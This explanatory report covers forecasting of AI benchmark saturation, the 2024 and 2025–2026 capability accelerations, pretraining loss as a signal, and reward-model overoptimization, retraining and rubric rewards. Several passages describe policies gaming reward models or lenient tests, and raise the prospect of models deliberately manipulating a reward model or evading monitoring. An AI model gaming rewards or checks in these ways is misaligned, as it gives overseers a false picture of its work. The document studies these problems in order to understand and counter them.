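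The 2025 benchmarks allow a more direct comparison, because Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated scores on three of them to January 2026.

| Benchmark | Extrapolation | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The two methods were about equally accurate on the first two benchmarks. The survey was far more accurate on RE-Bench, but Pimpale and colleagues had no public results from agents tuned for that benchmark, so their figure wasn't a forecast of the best possible score.

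On FrontierMath, extrapolation was more accurate than Todd's forecast. The formula in the previous section predicted a score of 90% in late December 2026, which was about three months too late, whereas Todd forecast 32% for that month. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because Ho and colleagues published its growth rate after Todd had made the forecast.

Extrapolation still requires judgement about which trend to extend. Cotra started from the long-run trend in time horizons, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her forecast only to 24 because she wasn't sure that the recent acceleration would last. Todd also compromised between the older, slower trend and the newer one, and regards this as a major reason for the low forecasts. He also thought too much in percentage points, and realized only later that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from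 10% to 20%. To avoid both mistakes, it is probably best to extrapolate the recent trend in logits and leave a wide margin in case the pace changes again.

### How much depends on who answers?

The respondents to the 2025 survey came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. A more sceptical group might well have given lower forecasts. Epoch AI found that the respondents who expected this by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were not significantly more or less accurate.

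Expecting fast progress did not reliably make forecasts more accurate in 2025. Cotra finished third in the survey but overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures in their own scenario, AI 2027, was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised that estimate to 75% in July 2026. The scenario predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were then too low, so a forecaster's bias in one year is a poor guide to correcting the next year's forecasts.

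Even the good result from 2025 is weak evidence. The organisers chose all five benchmarks for their relevance to AI research, and the same few companies' models set the records on them, so the outcomes were not independent: unusually good or late models would have shifted several scores together. The timing of a single release can also change how accurate a forecast appears. If Anthropic had published Claude Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified in December 2025 instead of the following April, the survey's forecast would have been 6 points too low instead of 7 points too high.

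## Can a jump in capability be seen before it makes tests obsolete?

People outside the laboratories usually see a jump in capability too late. If the best models start improving twice as fast, their public scores take months to move clearly off the old trend, and by then a benchmark score can have risen from 60% to near 90%. Laboratories can notice earlier because they test models before releasing them. But pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as a shared early indicator, barely moved during the acceleration of 2024.

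### One exceptional model or a faster trend

If the best models need Δ more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index to saturate a benchmark, and they gain g points a year, the time left is Δ / g years. Doubling the growth rate halves that time.

If a single model scores J points above the trend and later models build on its gain, every benchmark saturates J / g years earlier. If later models fall back to the old trend instead, the record score doesn't rise until the trend catches up, and only benchmarks within J points of saturation go stale early. The table shows the months left until saturation when g is 15 points a year and J is 5.

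| Points still needed | Old trend continues | One model jumps, later ones fall back | Jump lasts, same slope | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 30 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 12 |

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was hard to place in this table. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the index, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line through the company's earlier models. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was five months ahead of the trend. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the line. Because Opus 4.7 was a much cheaper model than Mythos Preview, it was a poor guide to whether the next model of Mythos Preview's size would also be close to the trend.

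Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times as large. A larger model brings forward gains that would have come later, but developers can't keep increasing size that fast. Todd considered the larger model one of the two most plausible of four explanations, and doubted another, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive.

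Mistaking a jump for a lasting change in the growth rate can produce wild forecasts. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculates that if time horizons kept doubling every month after Mythos Preview, seven doublings would take them from 87 hours to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. It warns that the doubling time is unlikely to stay constant. If time horizons instead doubled every 3.5 months, roughly the pace that *METR Time Horizons* reports for models released since 2024, they would reach 348 hours, or about nine weeks.

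### The acceleration of 2024

The best-documented change of slope is in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. This is the near-doubling mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration (the fitted slopes give 85%).

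Epoch AI refitted the lines to 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and two lines scored better than one on AIC in 90% of them. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. So there was very probably an acceleration, but its size and timing are much less certain.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. But the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, slightly after the interval for the breakpoint ends. The mismatch probably arises because these models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, and two connected lines can only approximate a jump by starting the steeper line too early.

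A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted results they had not been fitted to, on four measures of capability. On three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), the curve that did best gave reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

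The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so the faster rate of improvement may not apply to benchmarks of legal advice or creative writing. The WeirdML result is weak evidence, though, because the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

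The faster pace could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would probably fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power and developers could no longer scale up that training so quickly. The pace showed little sign of fading by June 2026, when Epoch AI's line through the leading reasoning models was still rising 14 points a year.

### How long a change takes to show

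Leading models scatter around their trend. The upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% band for the next leading model is about 5 points above the line, so a smaller gap is easy to dismiss as luck. If growth rises from g to m × g, the gap from the old line widens by (m − 1)g points a year. It reaches b points after

b / ((m − 1)g) years,

and in that time the best models gain

bm / (m − 1) points.

The old growth rate cancels out of the second expression, so if b = 5 and the growth rate doubles, models always gain 10 points before the change stands out. On a benchmark with the typical slope of 4, that gain would raise a score from 60% to 89%.

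For the 2024 change, the first expression gives a delay of about eight months, which matches what happened. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 in April 2024, and at the old slope the record would have reached about 131 by mid-September. Epoch AI estimates o1-mini's score at 136, but the 90% interval reaches down to 131, so o1-mini could still have fit the old trend. In December, o1 scored 142, with an interval from 140 to 144, while the old slope implied 133. Even then, a forecaster could not have known whether o1 was an exception or the start of a faster trend.

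### Anthropic since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a second acceleration, based on unusual access to the company's private data. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

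When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old pace. The broader estimate matters for public benchmarks because any company's model can saturate them. A benchmark that was 12 months from saturation at the old pace would last 6.3 months at 1.9 times that pace and 8.6 months at 1.4 times. The 1.4 estimate seems the better default, unless one expects Anthropic to keep setting the records.

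METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. If AI's contribution is the main cause, better models could steepen the trend again, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

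The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had the same single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when Anthropic's did not, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the trend has no particular reason to steepen again.

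The public scores fit both accounts, and outsiders can't tell from METR's evidence which is right. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Overall, METR judges the speed-up to be about 2x, but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

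Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to any such figure, arguing that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so "twice as fast" has no clear meaning. This matters less for forecasting saturation dates, because a forecaster only needs to predict when models will pass a certain value on the index and doesn't have to assume that each point represents the same amount of ability. The trend on that scale must still be regular enough to extend into the future.

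METR published its assessment 13 months after the acceleration began, but Anthropic had given a partial warning in August. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was more hesitant and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

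### What pretraining loss predicts

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in some text held back from training, take the probability p that the model gave to the correct token, then average the negative logarithms:

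loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's test text was about 0.904, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, or e^(−0.904). Perplexity, another common measure, is e^loss.

Loss is attractive as an early signal because a laboratory can measure it during pretraining. It is also harder to outgrow than a benchmark, since it has no pass mark and no text is perfectly predictable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using loss to compare developers. Pachocki also suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

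Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But that forecast leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. The table gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's index.

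| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which are 22 points apart with almost identical loss. If Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, as the two companies' models suggest, that gap is enough to raise a typical benchmark score from 14% to 86%. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

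Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit. A developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and a cap would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks. Kaplan would also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

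The historical record supports the main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have had no warning of the acceleration in 2024.

The curve has since become much steeper. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small.

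Even if the change is real, it doesn't justify multiplying a benchmark forecast's growth rate by seven. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out several months into the steep period, scored slightly below Epoch AI's existing trend line. A sudden fall in loss is better treated as a reason to test the new model early. Raw loss figures can't be compared between companies, because each company measures loss on its own text.

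### Small runs, checkpoints and unreleased models

Laboratories can look for a coming jump both before and after they know the final pretraining loss. Before a large run, they can train small models with the same methods and extrapolate the results to the planned size. During training, they save intermediate copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and can run the benchmark on each one. Checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage are especially useful because they show gains that the pretraining loss doesn't reflect. If the score on a benchmark has risen from 60% to 80% halfway through that stage, the finished model may well saturate the benchmark.

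Finished models can also go unreleased for months. OpenAI announced scores for o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Kaplan's charts include Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that were still unreleased on 4 December. The November model is well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Anthropic's own tests therefore have to work on models that the public trend doesn't yet include.

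The table shows the estimated warning each sign gives before a model's public release. The first three figures are rough guesses, because developers rarely publish their training schedules.

| Sign | Likely warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale runs | Six months or more | New methods may work differently at full size |
| Pretraining loss | Two to six months | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
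| Checkpoints during reinforcement learning | A few weeks to three months | The model may still improve a lot |
| Finished but unreleased models | Four months for o3, at least three for Anthropic's August model | The company may never release them |
| Public scores | None; the 2024 change took about eight months to stand out | Late by construction |

If growth doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the change would take about four months to stand out from the scatter. A laboratory whose internal models were four months ahead of public models would recognise the change at about the time it began to affect public scores.

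However, those signs cover only a laboratory's own models. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and nostalgebraist finds no sign of it in Anthropic's models that year, so Anthropic could have tested all its own checkpoints and still been surprised by o1.

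## How soon must a reward model be retrained?

A reward model needs retraining once the policy's answers differ too much from those the reward model was trained on, so no single interval suits every laboratory. Published intervals range from about a week to about a month.

### Why reward models age

A lab trains its reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers from its current policy, so the reward model learns only from the kinds of answer that policy gives. The usual method, Bradley–Terry, predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory.

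As reinforcement learning moves the policy away from those answers, the reward model has to extrapolate. The resulting errors don't average out, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores highly, including answers the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

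*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with an early Anthropic assistant. Many of the team's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. When the team scored a policy during training, its harmlessness scores were at the top edge of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were well inside it. So a policy can outgrow a reward model on some prompts and not others.

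Collecting more labels on answers from an earlier policy doesn't fully solve the reward model's loss of accuracy as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that even unlimited labels on the old answers generally leave the reward model less accurate on the current policy's answers than it could be. This is because a reward model can only approximate human judgement, and training finds the approximation that fits the old answers best.

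Better answers are also harder to compare. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on answers from three generations of policy, and it agreed with people on 74%, 70% and 67% of pairs, lowest for the best answers. It had been trained on answers from all three generations, so the decline can't be mainly because the answers were unfamiliar. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its helpfulness reward model agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs when they found one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they saw little or no difference.

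### How far a policy can safely move

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as the true reward.

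They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

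Here a sets how fast quality rises at first, b sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel the gain, and log is the natural logarithm. Both constants have to be fitted separately for each method. The reward peaks where the slope of the formula is zero:

best-of-n: a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

reinforcement learning: a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The true reward peaks at d = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. At d = 4 the gain is 4 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the selected answers are no better than the starting policy's, even though the reward model scores them higher than the answers selected at d = 2.

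The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak comes at about 150 samples per answer, and the gain disappears only at about 24 million. Few people would use that many by accident. Reinforcement learning can overshoot much more easily, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. The gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance under the second formula, so if quality peaks after 1,000 steps, it will be back where it started after about 2,700.

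The formulas also show how much gain is lost by missing the peak. The table gives the share of the peak gain that remains at different distances. This share doesn't depend on a or b.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.7 | Worse than at the start | 0% |

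A laboratory loses little by retraining its reward model at half the peak distance, so it doesn't need to know exactly where the peak is. The reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so waiting for that score to fall would be a mistake.

The natural signal for retraining a reward model is how far the policy has moved from its starting model. A laboratory can measure this distance as KL divergence, which it calculates from the two models' probabilities without any human labels. But it has to find a safe limit for its own training method, because reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality. The most direct way to set the limit is to collect human judgements at several distances in one run and see where quality stops rising.

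A more capable policy may not require retraining the reward model any sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, though the larger policy gained less. Larger reward models last longer. In the reinforcement-learning formula, b fell as the reward model grew, while a stayed about the same. The peak distance is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55.

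Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. However, a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact curve. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that the formulas may fail for models that can, which is a more serious limitation now than it was in 2022.

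### How much longer does a reward model last with more labels?

Gao and colleagues found that more labels reduce overoptimization, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

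√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K, the KL divergence, and log M, where M is the number of labels, limits the gain, so K should grow in line with log M. Ten times as many labels would then justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. This is because optimising against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where doubling an already large number of draws barely raises the expected maximum.

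The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results aren't enough to determine the exact formula, but they do show that returns to labelling diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

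The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that the laboratory chooses in advance which pairs to label, so it describes the value of collecting more labels of the same kind but doesn't establish how much a laboratory gains by labelling the current policy's answers.

### Retraining in rounds

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of fresh labels from their own formula. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k, so the total reward is

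k × (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining adds b·d·log k, where k is the number of reward models, so going from one to two adds as much as going from two to four or from four to eight. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested across several rounds. They also note that retraining does not fix the errors already reflected in a, such as those from noisy labels.

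Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the whole process. In each round they sampled answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, had a reward model with 7 billion parameters label them, trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They compared several ways of carrying work over from one round to the next:

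| What carries over | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Pooling the labels from every round | Using only the latest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, was clearly better than one round but worse than pooling |
| Reward models | Using only the latest | Averaging several reward models brought no clear gain, though it came close to pooling the labels when the reward models were larger |
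| The policy | Restarting from the original policy | Continuing from the last policy did worst, and blending the two improved steadily without catching up |

Optimizing against the first reward model pushed true reward below its starting level once KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, every way of combining the labels kept true reward positive at that KL divergence, provided the policy restarted each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. A laboratory that retrains its reward model too late may therefore have to discard the policy as well.

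For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Three rounds may not be enough in general, because the policy had only 410 million parameters, which may have limited how much it could improve. The best method also restarted the policy each round, so the distances did not accumulate as Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes.

Pooling gives the reward model more labels as well as fresher ones, so Bai and colleagues tested the effect of freshness alone by training two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used mostly early policies' answers, while the second drew equally from three generations of policies. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, so fresh answers help even without more labels.

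Keeping an outdated evaluator can be worse than having none. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) studied critics, which are models that write advice on a policy's attempts so that it can try again. The kinds of mistake the policy made changed during training. On a simulation of science experiments, a small model scored 82.9 with a critic trained alongside it, 79.1 with no critic, and 68.6 with a critic that was no longer updated. Reward models may not show the same pattern, because they give scores rather than written advice.

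### Retraining without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper option, which is to retrain the reward model on the old labels but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

where π is the probability that a policy gives the answer. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to give each answer, the pair counts four times as much. The laboratory already has these probabilities, so the correction needs no new answers or labels.

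On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% of the time with two corrections during training. A large reward model again judged the results. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judgements instead, the win rate was 57.0% without the corrections and 70.4% with them.

Reweighting may explain only a small part of the improvement. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far, so that it measures distance from the policy at the last retraining instead of from the original policy. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, changing the penalty alone raised that to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The team also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, because extreme weights make training unreliable. A pair that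 has become a million times more likely then counts at most about 1.4% more.

Reweighting also can't supply judgements about answers that are missing from the old data, and Ackermann and colleagues did not compare it with collecting fresh labels. Reweighting seems best suited to keeping a reward model usable for longer between rounds of labelling.

They also found that retraining too often can make results worse. Correcting the reward model after every 100,000 training samples gave better results than correcting it after every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect this is because part of the training algorithm resets at each correction and needs time to become accurate again.

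### What laboratories have disclosed

Two later papers from Meta add to the schedules in Bai and colleagues and *Llama 2*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's next general models, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

| Source | Schedule | Use of older labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | New reward models and policies about once a week | Mixed with the new ones |
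| *Llama 2* | 14 weekly batches of labels and five successive policies | Kept, along with public data |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Six rounds, with new labels in each | All used for the reward model |
| Nie and colleagues | 15 versions from January 2024 to April 2025 | Combined into regularly refreshed training sets |

If the Llama 2 batches came in consecutive weeks, Meta produced a new policy about every three weeks. The chatbots averaged about one version a month. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can quickly drop on a new policy's answers, so Meta collected labels on the latest policy's answers before each new round of tuning. For Llama 3, Meta also made the prompts more complex as the model improved.

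Nie and colleagues also describe a case of optimizing too hard against a reward model. They track each new version's win rate, which is how often the reward model prefers its answers to the previous version's. The win rate was usually between 50% and 65%, but for version 12 it was 70.7% on prompts from users and only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a week-long trial with real users, engagement depth, their measure of time and activity, fell by 2.9%. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again. Limiting the win rate is a practical substitute for limiting KL divergence, although the threshold is based largely on one failure.

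Some developers don't retrain at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses a ready-made public reward model and no new human labels. It adds a penalty for long answers because earlier training had made answers longer without a matching gain in usefulness. Every five steps, the developers checked reward-model scores on prompts outside the training set. This check can detect overfitting to the training prompts, but not a reward model that rewards the wrong thing.

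The published retraining schedules count weeks or versions, and none gives a KL divergence at which the developer retrains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable schedules for their current models. The weekly and monthly figures are best read as examples of what was practical for a particular team.

### How to test a reward model

The best-known public test of reward models is RewardBench, released in 2024. It gives a reward model two answers to each prompt and measures how often the better one gets the higher score. As reward models improved, the best scores came close to the maximum, and a harder version, RewardBench 2, followed in 2025. It uses new prompts, and the reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Reward models average about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

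Some of that drop comes from the format. If a reward model preferred the correct answer to any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would prefer the correct answer to all three wrong answers only 73% of the time. The new version can therefore separate good reward models better even where the individual comparisons are no harder.

A high score on such a test doesn't guarantee a good policy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) chose three reward models for their results on two other tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and trained the same starting model against each. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the starting model scored 62.4 and the three resulting policies scored 87.0, 80.7 and 69.8. The lowest score came from a reward model built for many languages, so part of the gap may reflect the reward models' different purposes.

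A public test also can't show whether a reward model has gone stale for a particular policy, because the answers in it are fixed and come from other models. The Llama 2 team had a better check, which set aside 1,000 examples from each new batch of labels, so the test data changed along with the policy.

If a reward model's accuracy falls on the newest batch, the model may be out of date, or the answers may have become too similar for anyone to rank reliably. A laboratory can find out which by retraining on part of the new batch and testing on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the reward model was stale. If it doesn't, more labels of the same kind will probably not help much, and the laboratory may need harder prompts or more expert judges.

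### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check the answers to some tasks, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Mellum 2's developers used only such tasks for reinforcement learning. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this avoided the need to train a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the training signal.

A sound check doesn't need retraining, because a correct answer remains correct however much the policy changes. A flawed check can still fail as the policy finds ways around it, as with the lenient tests that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. Even a sound check stops being informative once the policy can solve the problems, because the policy learns nothing when all its answers to a problem earn the same reward. If the algorithm compares eight answers per problem, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time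 gets all eight right less than 1% of the time. That rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%.

Rewards for easy requirements level off quickly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trained models to write and answer peer reviews, using separate rewards for qualities such as correct formatting and proper tool use. The formatting and tool rewards levelled off within the first 100 training steps, while the reward for avoiding made-up claims kept rising throughout training. The developers kept the two that levelled off because the models could lose those basic skills without them.

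Developers who rely on checkable rewards have to keep finding harder problems. The Mellum 2 team, for example, added more difficult mathematics for the long-reasoning version of its model. A problem set goes stale much as a benchmark does, so a developer can use the rise in the policy's success rate to estimate when the problems will become too easy. It is harder to forecast when a reward model will go stale, because its errors depend on which outputs a particular policy shifts toward. A rubric can fail either because the policy already satisfies it or because the policy shifts toward outputs that the rubric scores wrongly.

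## When do rubrics stop working, and how are they renewed?

A rubric criterion stops helping to train the policy once every sampled answer meets it. It becomes harmful once the policy learns to get credit from the judge model without meeting the criterion. Developers have begun to renew rubrics during training, either at every step or when scores cluster near the maximum. They report gains of about 1 to 9 points, but on different tests and against different baselines. Partway through a run, a developer can roughly estimate when a criterion will stop helping, but none of the methods below forecasts this before the run starts.

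### How a rubric becomes a reward

For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. A judge model then marks every answer on every criterion. In *DR Tulu*, which describes the training of a model that writes research reports, the reward is

S = Σ wₖmₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and the mark mₖ is 0, 0.5 or 1. Faults have negative weights. Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria, with weights 2 and 1, and a fault with weight −1. An answer that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and commits the fault scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

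Most of these methods train the policy with GRPO, the algorithm described earlier that compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (S − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A criterion that every answer meets, or that none does, cancels out of the advantage, as in the earlier example of the four scripts. *RuACT* (2026) points out that giving such a criterion more weight doesn't help, because the extra weight cancels too.

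If each of n answers independently has probability p of meeting a criterion, the probability that they all meet it or all fail it is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. In either case the criterion has no effect on training, and the table shows how often this happens.

| Pass rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | under 1% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
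| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

With eight sampled answers, a criterion is inactive more than half the time once its pass rate exceeds about 92%. Sampling 16 answers raises that threshold to about 96% but doubles the cost of sampling.

Inactive criteria, which either all or none of the sampled answers meet, are common. In one training run on medical questions, *RuACT* found that every answer met the criterion in 36% of cases and none did in another 25%, so about 61% of the judge's criterion checks had no effect on learning.

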